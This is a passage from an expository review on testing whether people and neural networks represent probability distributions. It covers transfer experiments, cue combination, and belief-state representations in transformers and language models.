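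Lippl and colleagues require only that the inferred model be self-consistent, even if it doesn't match the world. The driver who failed the ideal-observer test could therefore pass this test if the same wrong prior explained their behavior in both tasks.

### Predicting a second task from the first

Suppose a system represents a quantity x by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the first task it has to report x², and squared error determines its score. When it is certain of x, it can simply output the square. When it is uncertain, the best report is the average of x² over the distribution. Lippl and colleagues use "marginalisation" for any averaging of this kind, including working out an expected payoff. For a normal distribution,

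average of x² = μ² + σ²

average of exp(x) = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Now the experimenter makes the input noisy. If the mean is 3 and the system answers 13, its variance must be 4. In the second task the system learns to report exp(x), practising only on clear inputs. For the noisy input, the model predicts an answer of exp(3 + 4/2) = exp(5), or about 148. A system that ignored its uncertainty would answer exp(3), or about 20.

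We chose the variance to give 13 on the first task, so that answer tests nothing. But the same choice fixes the prediction for the second task, where a rule of thumb that gave the right answer on the first can fail. For example, a system might take the function's value at 3 and add half the variance times the function's curvature there (the rate at which its slope changes). The curvature of x² is 2, so this rule also gives 9 + 4 = 13. The curvature of exp(x) at 3 is about 20, so the rule gives about 20 + 40 = 60 on the second task, compared with the correct 148.

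However, the figure of 148 depends on the distribution being normal. A system that gave 1 and 5 a probability of one half each would also have a mean of 3 and answer 13 on the first task, but it would answer about 76 on the second. For any answer above exp(3), we can find a distribution with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 that produces it. If the experimenter may choose the shape of the distribution after seeing the second answer, model indeterminacy returns.

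The experimenter can prevent this by committing to a family of distributions in advance or by adding tasks. Lippl and colleagues rely mainly on adding tasks. Each new function has to fit the same distribution, and if the fit requires an increasingly complicated distribution, they would take that as evidence that the system uses a heuristic. They accept that the evidence comes in degrees and don't say how many tasks would be enough.

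### Changing variables

Their other test uses the rule for turning a distribution over x into a distribution over some function of x. Suppose that x has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the task is to report the most probable value of y = exp(x). It is tempting to answer exp(1), or about 2.7. But the exponential spreads high values of x over a wide range of y, which lowers their density. The density of y is

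p(log y) / y

where p is the density of x. It is highest at exp(μ − σ²), which here is exp(0) = 1.

| What the system reports about exp(x) | When x is certainly 1 | When x has mean 1 and variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable value | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Median | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Value that ignores uncertainty | 2.7 | 2.7 |

All four systems would behave alike in training if the inputs were all clear. Two of them still behave alike afterwards, because the median of exp(x) is always the exponential of the median of x. An answer of 2.7 therefore doesn't show that a system ignores its uncertainty. The experimenter has to choose a scoring rule for which uncertainty changes the best answer, for instance by rewarding only answers very close to the truth, which favours the most probable value.

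Lippl and colleagues suggest asking people to predict how long a car will take between two intersections. Participants would practise in good visibility and then make predictions in poor visibility. The effect would be hard to detect with the numbers from our road, so the experiment would need much greater uncertainty. If the posterior is centred on 25 mph and the intersections are a tenth of a mile apart, someone who ignores uncertainty would predict 14.4 seconds. The most probable time is 13.9 seconds on a clear day and 13.6 in fog.

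In a related design, the car's distance is uncertain as well as its speed. A distant fast car and a nearby slow one can arrive at the same moment, so finding the most probable arrival time requires adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of distance and speed that lead to each time (marginalisation again), then choosing the time with the highest total (a MAP estimate).

### Why combining cues can't serve as a test

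When people combine two cues, they often give more weight to the more reliable one, and many researchers have treated this as evidence of probabilistic representation. Lippl and colleagues argue that it can't be evidence of this, even if the experimenter can predict how people combine the cues from their behaviour on each cue alone.

On a clear day, as before, a camera reading of 30 mph leads to an estimate of 25 mph. A microphone with the same noise gives a reading of 35 mph, which on its own leads to an estimate of 27.5 mph. To combine the readings, Bayes' rule multiplies both likelihoods by the prior, and the most probable speed is (30 + 35 + 20)/3, or 28.3 mph. Minimizing the sum of the two squared errors and a penalty on unusual speeds gives the same answer. Because logarithms turn products into sums, adding objective functions leads to the same predictions as MAP estimation, whatever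 the prior.

MAP estimation is a probabilistic computation, and a system that represents probabilities may well need it, but performing it doesn't show whether a system represents them. Some marginalisation tasks have the same weakness. The average of 2x + 1 over a normal distribution is 2μ + 1 whatever the variance, so averaging a straight-line function gives the same answer as plugging in the best estimate. The test therefore needs curved functions or asymmetric payoffs.

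The two sorts of computation are less distinct than Lippl and colleagues suggest. Without using probability, we could describe averaging exp(x) over a normal distribution as blurring the function with a bell-shaped filter whose width grows with the noise. This description also predicts 148. Lippl and colleagues would reply that nobody had a reason to choose that filter before probability theory supplied one. But probability theory contributes to cue combination too. Each cue's own estimate already includes the penalty on unusual speeds, so adding the objective functions behind the two estimates would count the penalty twice and give 26.25 mph. Bayes' rule explains why it should count once.

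### Does a fixed level of uncertainty constrain nothing?

Lippl and colleagues give another reason why the level of uncertainty must vary. They say that if σ is always the same, then for any pattern of responses g(μ) there is a function f whose average over the normal distribution is g(μ). The claim that a system marginalises would then rule nothing out.

This claim is too strong as stated, because averaging over a normal distribution produces only very smooth functions. For example, no f gives an average that jumps from 0 to 1 when the mean passes 20 mph. If f must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability or a limited payoff would, and the standard deviation is 3.5 mph, the average can't rise by more than about 0.11 for each extra mile per hour.

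A wave in g with height 1 and wavelength L requires a wave in f with height exp(2π²σ²/L²), which grows quickly as L shrinks. For the same standard deviation, the height in f is about 1.9 when L is 20 mph, 12 when L is 10 mph and 19,000 when L is 5 mph.

A weaker version of the claim is correct. If f can be anything, no finite experiment at a single level of uncertainty can refute marginalisation, because a polynomial can pass through any finite set of measured responses and every polynomial g is the average of some polynomial f. For example, μ² is the average of x² − σ². Such an experiment can refute marginalisation if the experimenter knows f or the limits on it. Varying the uncertainty is still the better design, because practice on clear inputs reveals f directly.

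### Transfer to new payoffs

In a third proposed experiment, people judge whether an arrow is rotated clockwise or anticlockwise of a grating, and may opt out for a smaller but certain reward. They then learn a second task in which they can't opt out and one correct answer earns a larger reward than the other. They practise with images from only part of the original quality range. The experimenter then restores the full range and checks whether the model from the first task predicts their choices in the second.

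Suppose a system judges whether a car exceeds 20 mph. In the first task, a correct answer earns 1 point and opting out earns 0.7. The posterior probability of speeding passes 0.7 at a reading of 23.7 mph on a clear day and 31.7 mph in fog. In the second task, a correct "speeding" earns 1 point and a correct "not speeding" earns 3, so the best policy is to answer "speeding" only when its probability is above 0.75. The cut-off is then 24.8 mph on a clear day and 35.1 mph in fog. If the system has practised the second task only on clear days, and uses a cut-off of 35.1 mph the first time it does that task in fog, it has transferred as the model predicts.

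Yet a system could do this without probabilities. It might score each reading by its distance from 20 mph on clear days, and by that distance divided by 3.16 in fog. Practice on clear days would teach it a new cut-off of 4.77, which in fog corresponds to a reading 15.1 mph above 20, exactly as before. When there are only two possibilities, any score that rises with the probability will work. The experiment would therefore show that both tasks use the same scale of certainty, and that this scale already accounts for the fog, but not that the scale is made up of probabilities.

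The experimenter could learn more by announcing the new payoffs instead of letting people find the cut-off by practice, since people would then have to know what probability a score stands for. But this assumes that 3 points are worth three times as much to them as 1 point. And because a shift in values can always offset a shift in beliefs, several combinations of beliefs and values will predict the same choices in both tasks if the values shift in the same way in each. Passing the test therefore shows that some probability distribution fits the system's behaviour consistently, but not which one.

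### Bayesian transfer in people

Experimenters had already used a similar idea, called Bayesian transfer. In Bayesian decision theory, a task consists of a prior, a likelihood and payoffs. Maloney and Mamassian pointed out in 2009 that a learner could behave optimally by storing a separate table of responses for each combination of prior and noise. They proposed changing one component partway through the experiment, since only a learner that relied on such tables would then need fresh practice.

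Sato and Kording (2014) ran such a test in *How much to trust the senses*. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes it in detail. For 400 trials, people made estimates under one prior, either narrow or wide, with cues of low and high reliability. The prior then switched, and for 200 trials people saw only one of the two cues. When the other cue returned, without feedback, they immediately gave it a different weight from before. This rules out a separate table for each combination of prior and cue.

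Under the stricter test, however, the transfer is not evidence that probabilities are represented. The distributions were normal and the payoff depended on squared error, so the best answer was also the most probable value. As Lippl and colleagues point out, a system that adds a penalty to a squared error would have transferred just as well.

The experiment in *Implicit knowledge of visual uncertainty guides decisions with asymmetric outcomes* (Whiteley and Sahani, 2008) avoids this problem. People judged which of two images was shifted further to one side, and the possible answers carried different rewards. The best choice depended on how uncertain people were about the positions, as well as on which positions were most probable. People came close to the optimal strategy even without immediate feedback, so they are unlikely to have found it by trial and error. Lippl and colleagues count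 this as evidence consistent with marginalisation, and say that work on Bayesian transfer in general has produced the best evidence so far for probabilistic representations. But Whiteley and Sahani compared people's choices with an optimal strategy, not with predictions from the same people's behaviour on an earlier task. Because the judgement had only two answers, people could also have used a score of certainty that isn't a probability.

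### Partial transfer

Later experiments found less Bayesian transfer. Kiryakova and colleagues asked people to locate a hidden octopus from eight dots scattered around it. One octopus usually stayed in a small area and another moved around more, which gave two priors. After three blocks of 300 trials, the experimenters introduced dots spread twice as widely as any before. For the octopus that moved more, we calculate from their settings that the best weight on the dots fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

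The 26 participants did not give the new dots significantly less weight than the familiar ones (p = 0.10). Another 12 people received a hint that one octopus moved more than the other, and they reduced the weight (p = 0.03), though it stayed well above the optimum. A third group saw all three spreads from the start and still relied too much on the dots. Much of the excess weight was therefore not due to a failure to transfer.

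Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) devised a transfer score in *Are we really Bayesian?* to separate the two problems. They first used each person's behaviour to estimate how variable that person believed the prior and the cue to be. They then divided the observed change in the person's weight by the change these estimates predicted. If the weight should drop from 0.8 to 0.5 but drops only to 0.65, the score is 0.5. This score resembles probabilistic transfer because it allows for people who have the wrong model.

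Participants had to find a coin in a pond from the splashes around it. When a familiar cue appeared with a familiar prior for the first time, the average score was about 0.5. Learning the two priors one after the other gave no clear advantage over learning them together. In a second experiment, the new cue had a spread that nobody had practised:

| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
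| New spread between two practised ones | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| New spread wider than any practised one | 0.35 | 0.40 |

These are medians, and individual scores varied widely. The difference was significant only in the second, larger data set. The scores are also unreliable when people put nearly all their weight on the splashes, as many did here, so Lin and colleagues had to exclude some participants.

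A system that applied Bayes' rule to a full model of the task should do equally well inside and outside the practised range. Lin and colleagues suggest that people had instead learned an approximate mapping from what they saw to a posterior, which was accurate only near their past experience. The researchers also tried alternatives, including a linear rule and a memory of individual past examples, but these fitted the data worse than the Bayesian model. The coin task has the same limitation as Sato and Kording's, though. With bell curves and a symmetrical reward, even a perfect score would not distinguish averaging from adding objective functions.

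*In search of uncertainty* (Koblinger, 2024) reports results more favourable to the Bayesian account. In one set of experiments, people appeared to keep track of their uncertainty about several features at once, and their reports of uncertainty about orientation did not seem to depend on a stand-in such as contrast. In another, people updated complicated internal models in a Bayesian way when the task's statistics changed. The second result concerns changes to what people should expect, so it is closer to Bayesian transfer than to a test with a new curved function or payoff.

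### Why a failure is hard to interpret

Lopsided payoffs are a better test than symmetrical ones, and people often do badly with them. In *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* (2015), participants timing a response under symmetrical payoffs averaged 2,301 milliseconds, almost exactly the optimum of 2,300. When responding late was the greater risk, the optimum given their variability was about 2,030 milliseconds. They averaged 2,146, having shifted a little over half as far as they should have.

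In *Visual estimation under risk*, Landy, Goutcher and colleagues (2007) had people bet on the average orientation of a texture, with rewards and penalties for different ranges. When the texture became more variable, some adjusted their bets nearly optimally, but others did not.

One explanation is that people lack a probability distribution to average over, and another is that they have one but average badly. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (2019) supports the second. Its participants saw a graph of the distribution of errors and had to mark the best point to aim for. Their choices were suboptimal even though they did not have to represent the distribution themselves. The cause may be difficulty combining probabilities with rewards, or their attitude to risk.

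The same question arises for networks, and the answer depends partly on how their activity encodes a distribution. If the activity consists of samples, a later stage can apply any function to each sample and average the results. In a distributed distributional code, the activity stores the averages of a fixed set of functions. Suppose the stored averages are 3 for x and 13 for x². A later stage that has learned the function x² − 2x + 1 from clear inputs can use the same weights at any level of noise to get the function's average, which here is 13 − 6 + 1 = 8. But it can't get the average of exp(x) from these two numbers. The code would need to store the averages of more functions, and transfer would depend on how well a combination of those functions matches the new one.

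Probabilistic population codes have no such built-in route. Beck and others showed in 2011 that a network receiving such a code could learn to marginalise for several functions. But Lippl and colleagues note that what the network learns at one level of uncertainty need not carry over correctly to another. A new output layer trained only on clear inputs could therefore fail in fog even if the hidden layer encodes an accurate posterior, which makes failure less informative than success.

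The grafting test doesn't fill this gap, because a sum of objective functions also explains how a network combines cues.

### Could a system learn to transfer?

Fast learning alone is weak evidence that a system represents probabilities. Koblinger and colleagues observe that engineers can retrain only the last layer or so of an ordinary deep network and get excellent performance on a related task after very little practice. Probabilistic transfer requires the system to answer correctly at levels of uncertainty it has not practiced on the new task.

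A system might have learned even this kind of transfer. A network trained on hundreds of functions at many levels of noise might discover how answers tend to change as the noise increases, and apply that to the next function. Lippl and colleagues would not see this as a problem. They expect transfer to emerge gradually from learning or evolution, because a system that has it needs less practice.

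If the network gives the right averages for functions unlike any in its training, it is using its uncertainty as probability theory requires, however it came to do so. Interpolating between stored cases might be enough to explain its success if it succeeds only with functions much like those it was trained on. We can check this in an artificial network because we know what it was trained on, but it is much harder to check in people. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier studies found good transfer when the noise came from something familiar, such as visual contrast, which people have had a lifetime to learn about.

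### How fast a network relearns

Transfer can also help distinguish between algorithms that give identical outputs. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system’s algorithm* (2025), measured how quickly trained networks learned new tasks. Their simplest task was to output 2x + 2. One algorithm doubles x, then adds 2, while another adds 1 to x, then doubles the result. To learn 4x + 2, the first algorithm only needs to multiply by 4 instead of 2, but the second must also change the number it adds from 1 to 0.5. For 4x + 4, the second needs one change and the first needs two.

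They trained 100 small networks on 2x + 2, then retrained each on six such pairs of new tasks, such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4. They attributed an algorithm to a network if it learned the tasks favouring that algorithm faster in at least five of the six pairs. By this measure, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first and 33 fitted neither description.

Other methods could not reliably find the same division. A linear probe could read both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer, as expected, since both are simple functions of the input. Patterns of activity were no more alike within the two groups than between them, and the weights were only slightly more alike. In 100 attempts, a decoder given all 101 weights and biases of each network predicted its category with 65% accuracy at best, and no more than 55% in the other 99 attempts. Performance on the original task, or on inputs far outside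 the training range, didn't separate the groups either.

Morrison and colleagues calculate that if each pair were a coin toss, about 22% of networks would be assigned an algorithm by chance, and the probability of at least 67 out of 100 being assigned one would be below 10⁻¹³. This overstates the evidence, because the six pairs are nearly the same question with different multipliers, so their results are unlikely to be independent. They also added two more pairs and repeated the classification with every set of six out of the eight, finding an average agreement of about 0.85. But any two of those sets share at least four pairs, so some agreement is inevitable. The networks seem to differ consistently, but it is less clear that they differ in which of the two algorithms they follow.

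They also trained two sets of 60 image classifiers. Each classifier had to sort four shapes into two groups and combine the result with features such as colour and size. A network might detect both shapes in a group with one joint detector, or detect each shape separately. A network with joint detectors should learn a new grouping of the shapes more slowly than other changes to the rule. For flat shapes, the method attributed joint detectors to 29 networks and separate ones to 24. For pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36. Again, standard comparisons of activity and weights did not reliably recover these categories.

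A small network that they built by hand raises a more serious difficulty. Its parts plainly double the input and then add 2. When they retrained it with ordinary gradient descent on squared error, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. But it learned 4x + 4 faster when they added a penalty on differences between the weights to the learning rule. By the method's test, the network was now using the other algorithm, although its weights, activity and outputs at the start of retraining were exactly the same.

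Morrison and colleagues see two ways to respond. If the parts of a network determine its algorithm, the method got this case wrong, and we have no independent reason to trust it in other cases. Alternatively, the speed of relearning could define which algorithm a network has. Morrison (2024) defends the second option in *Algorithms for Neural Networks* and accepts that a network's algorithm then depends on its learning rule and training data. This definition can't apply to a network that no longer learns.

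Probabilistic transfer has a milder form of this problem. The system still has to learn the second task, even if only on clear inputs, and two learning rules could generalize differently from the same practice to foggy inputs. The result therefore depends on both the trained network's hidden layer and the method used to train the new output. An experimenter can reduce the dependence on the training method by repeating the test with several learning rules.

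Relearning can also be slower for a system that represents probabilities. Lin and colleagues describe a design in which the prior and the noise both change but the best policy stays the same. On our road, the variances of the prior and the noise might both rise from 25 to 100, leaving the best estimate halfway between 20 mph and the reading. Someone who had learned only to choose the halfway point could carry on, but someone who represented the two variances separately would have to relearn both, and their estimates should get worse for a while before they recover.

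## Do next-token predictors encode beliefs about hidden states?

A language model is a network trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises cross-entropy on the token that comes next. Because cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, the best outputs are the true probabilities of the possible next tokens. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence.

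In several of the earlier tasks, a network could discard the width of the posterior without making its estimates worse. Predicting a sequence can require a network to keep information that it doesn't need for the next token, much as adding a second task can, because a detail of the past that doesn't affect the next token can still matter for a later one.

### Updating a belief state

A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states. At each step it outputs a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The belief state is the probability distribution over the current hidden state, given the tokens so far.

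*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. We can name its three hidden states Zero, One and Random, after the token that comes next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 1. Zero can't produce it, One always does, and Random does half the time, so the joint probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 1/6. The process then moves from One to Random, or from Random to Zero. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities and T_x is a table of the probabilities of outputting x while moving from each state to each other state, then

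new η = η T_x / (sum of the entries of η T_x)

| Tokens so far | Zero | One | Random | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs. If the next token is 1, an observer who had seen 0, 1 knows that a 0 must follow, while one who had seen 1, 0 can only guess. A predictor that kept only its current next-token probabilities could not distinguish the two cases.

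A recurrent network has to store the difference in its hidden activity to predict as well as possible. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it could work out what it needs each time it predicts. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) credits the 2024 paper with showing that transformers that minimise next-token loss must represent the distribution over the entire future. But in that paper, Shai and colleagues called the implication much less obvious for transformers and treated it as a hypothesis.

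### The first experiments

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from known processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states are points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the points that an observer can reach form a fractal. At each token position, they recorded the network's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that every layer adds to. A linear probe trained to predict the correct belief states from these numbers reproduced the fractal.

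The pattern emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, but one fitted after the belief states were shuffled among the inputs mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. Because the probe was linear, it could do little of the inference itself.

However, in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the network didn't need to represent anything beyond its own output. The second process outputs two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if those two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the belief states linearly, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances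 between next-token probabilities (0.31).

This is good evidence that the networks kept information they would need only later. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the networks perform Bayesian updates. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states, so the task doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

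### Several hidden processes at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one sequence of tokens. Each of the 432 possible tokens stood for one combination of the five outputs, but nothing in the data indicated this. A belief about the joint state of all five processes takes 242 numbers. Because the processes are independent, five separate beliefs hold the same information in ten numbers, two for each process. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the 120-dimensional residual stream.

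They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, they used more dimensions later in training. The early representation is the one a reasoner would use if it wrongly assumed that the processes were independent. It fails the ideal-observer criterion, although it may be a good approximation.

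This compression is closer to minimal than anything Kalburge and Lengyel found in their networks. But a direction with little variance can still carry information, so finding few dimensions doesn't prove that the network discarded the rest. In these processes, too, beliefs and next-token probabilities determine each other.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. It proves that an observer who sees both outputs, and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents, can keep those beliefs separate. A linear probe recovered both beliefs from a transformer trained on the combined sequence of outputs, with an R² of at least 0.992.

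That figure needs to be compared with the result for an untrained network. When the agents acted in the swapped order, the probe reached at least 0.83 before any training. The sequences were only eight tokens long, and a random network preserves much of what a short input contains. Training still reduced the probe's error by a factor of 40 to 280.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these beliefs. In the network's activity, they replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the other belief alone. They compared the network's next-token probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the mixed pair. The edit closed about 98% of the gap. Moving the belief only part of the way gave predictions close to the correct intermediate ones.

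In two of their setups, which included a different type of agent, the edit worked less well, and in one case it moved the predictions away from the target. They don't know why. They also found that a linear probe can read the belief from directions that the network makes little use of in producing its output, so they had to fit a separate map from beliefs to activity.

The edit came after the last layer, so it tests how the network turns a belief into a prediction, but not how it revises the belief when another token arrives. To test the revision, we would have to edit the belief at an earlier point and check the predictions several tokens later.

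Another of their results is hard to explain without belief states. If we hide one agent's outputs, an optimal observer can no longer keep the two beliefs separate and needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In all ten comparisons, networks trained on these reduced sequences used more dimensions than networks trained on the full ones, with averages of about 27 and 16, even though they received less information.

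### Which hidden states are the beliefs about?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the hidden states. The sequences alone don't determine them. Suppose a roadside sensor reports "dim" or "bright" every minute. One engineer models the weather as clear or foggy, and another as thin haze or thick haze:

| | Clear | Fog | Thin haze | Thick haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dim" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
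| Probability of fog (or thick haze) next, after "dim" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Probability of fog (or thick haze) next, after "bright" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Both engineers start by giving each state a probability of 0.5. After one "dim", the first gives fog a probability of 0.72 and the second gives thick haze 0.78. But both give the next "dim" a probability of 0.56, and their predictions for every later reading will also match, apart from rounding in the table.

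The two beliefs are related by

probability of fog = 0.1 + 0.8 × probability of thick haze

A linear probe that recovers the probability of fog therefore recovers the corresponding probability of thick haze with exactly the same R². Causal edits can't distinguish the two either, because setting a new probability of fog is the same edit as setting the corresponding probability of thick haze.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal one. But both weather models are minimal, since each has two states and no one-state model produces these sequences, so this criterion doesn't determine which one a network would represent. Ehrlich and colleagues' result about interacting agents has a similar limit. They prove that any process with two output streams can be described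 as two agents responding to each other, but leave open which of several possible divisions a network would represent.

The two weather models assign the same probability to every future sequence of readings. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) shows how to convert any finite model of this kind to a standard form, so that two models generate the same process exactly when their standard forms match. To check this for the two weather models, it would be enough to compare their probabilities for the eight possible sequences of three readings. A network that predicts the sensor perfectly has a definite probability for "dim", but nothing in its training makes 0.72 its probability of fog.

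### Beliefs that aren't probabilities of hidden states

Some processes have no finite set of hidden states that a network could hold beliefs about. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on one such process, the Bloch Walk, which a single quantum bit can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. When a process has three hidden states, every belief is a mixture of the three corners of a triangle. The beliefs in the Bloch Walk lie in a disc, where every point on the edge counts as a corner because it isn't a mixture of other points in the disc.

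They also used a process that no finite quantum system can generate, although a model with three real dimensions can. The networks were ordinary transformers and recurrent networks. After a linear map, the angles between their representations matched the angles between the correct vectors with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. For beliefs over the states of an approximate classical model with a three-token memory, the R² was 0.42 to 0.56 for the first process and 0.36 for the second. The fit was poor for untrained networks.

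"Quantum" describes the mathematics of the smallest model, not the hardware. An ordinary network can store points in a disc as easily as points in a triangle. A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could also generate either process, so a classical description is still possible. But as Riechers and colleagues point out, the vectors these networks represent need not be probability distributions over any hidden variable. They still determine the probabilities of all future sequences.

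### Language models reading unfamiliar processes

These networks were trained on millions of sequences from one source. A language model trained on text can also learn a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the sequences are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

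The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. In most cases, the largest model described in detail then predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters. A model could reach that accuracy by storing recent letters, so the accuracy doesn't show that the model tracks a belief state.

Linear probes of the activity gave better evidence. At the best layer, their R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored near zero. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a similar shuffling test, because a probe flexible enough to fit any target could also succeed on new examples. Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the activity contained information about beliefs beyond the next-token probabilities. It did where the theory predicted it would, but not in Mess3, where belief states and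 next-token probabilities are equivalent.

Inserting the appropriate belief into the part of the activity that the probe had identified kept predictions about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This supports the claim that the network uses the encoded belief, at least in the step from belief to prediction.

But the activity contained more information than the models used. A linear readout trained on the true probabilities usually predicted the next letter better than the model's own output. Probes could also recover beliefs for different versions of a process more accurately than the correct beliefs alone would allow, so the activity included other information about the sequence. The researchers selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models develop such representations.

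### Looking for belief states in text

Nobody knows the hidden Markov model behind English, if there is one, so nobody can calculate the correct belief state after a sentence. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activity in one of eight directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with a probability of 95% and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Since Jerpelea knew these probabilities and had the model that wrote the text, he or she could calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions at every token.

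A small transformer trained only on the text represented this posterior moderately well. A linear probe had an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact posterior. On the same documents, the probe's R² was 0.41 for a second transformer trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere on the ring. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the words' evidence about the current direction, which can be used without any information about the ring. The two networks did equally well before the first switch, when information about the ring can't help, so the difference of 0.08 probably reflects what the first network learned about how the direction changes.

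Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without first training it on a process with known hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs over a few hidden states would. In a test on a small transformer with five known processes, the method found all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, it found 13 candidate groups.

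A group of unrelated features can also fill a triangle. Levinson therefore tested whether the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three groups assembled at random did. That comparison is weak, because if passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time.

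Only one candidate both passed and responded well when Levinson pushed the activity towards a corner of the triangle. The corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person in grammar. The candidate scored 0.42 for steering, but the random groups scored up to 0.36. Its advantage in prediction held only near the corners, not in the middle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Without a correct posterior for comparison, even a perfect triangle could represent a blend of writing styles instead of uncertainty about which style is present.

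Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) show in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the shape of a model's activity causally affects its output probabilities. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Both the activity and the output probabilities for the seven days formed a loop. Moving the activity along its loop shifted the probability smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent. But each question has one correct answer that follows from the prompt, so the spread over neighbouring days measures how the model errs, and there is no posterior over hidden states to compare it with.

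### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. They assumed that each training document comes from one of many hidden Markov models. To continue a document well, a network has to infer which model produced it, and it can do the same with the examples in a prompt. The network then has to infer both which process is generating the sequence and which state that process is in. Balcells and colleagues mainly studied the second inference, after the predictions had levelled off.

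Testing whether a language model updates its predictions as Bayes' rule requires takes a specific hypothesis about its prior. The model's next-token probabilities sum to one at each step, so multiplying them together always gives a consistent distribution over sequences. With that distribution as its prior, the model updates its predictions about text exactly as Bayes' rule requires, whatever its weights.

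Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, considered data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian's probability of heads must then stay the same on average when another toss arrives, a condition known as the martingale property. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the next toss a 0.667 probability of heads. Another head would raise this to 0.692 and a tail would lower it to 0.615, and

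0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667

If a model moved to 0.75 after a head and 0.60 after a tail, the average would be 0.70. The model would be giving the toss after next a higher chance of heads than the next toss, with nothing in the data to justify the difference. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink as it should with more data. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

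The result counts against the hypothesis that the models treat the data as tosses of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, but it doesn't exclude a prior in which the bias can change. Text is full of trends and repeated patterns, so a model trained on text might well have such a prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), however, found that language models broadly follow Bayesian updates for biased coins, and that the deviations come mainly from poor priors. The two findings are compatible, because an update can be roughly the right size and still fail an exact test.

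### Do the different readings agree?

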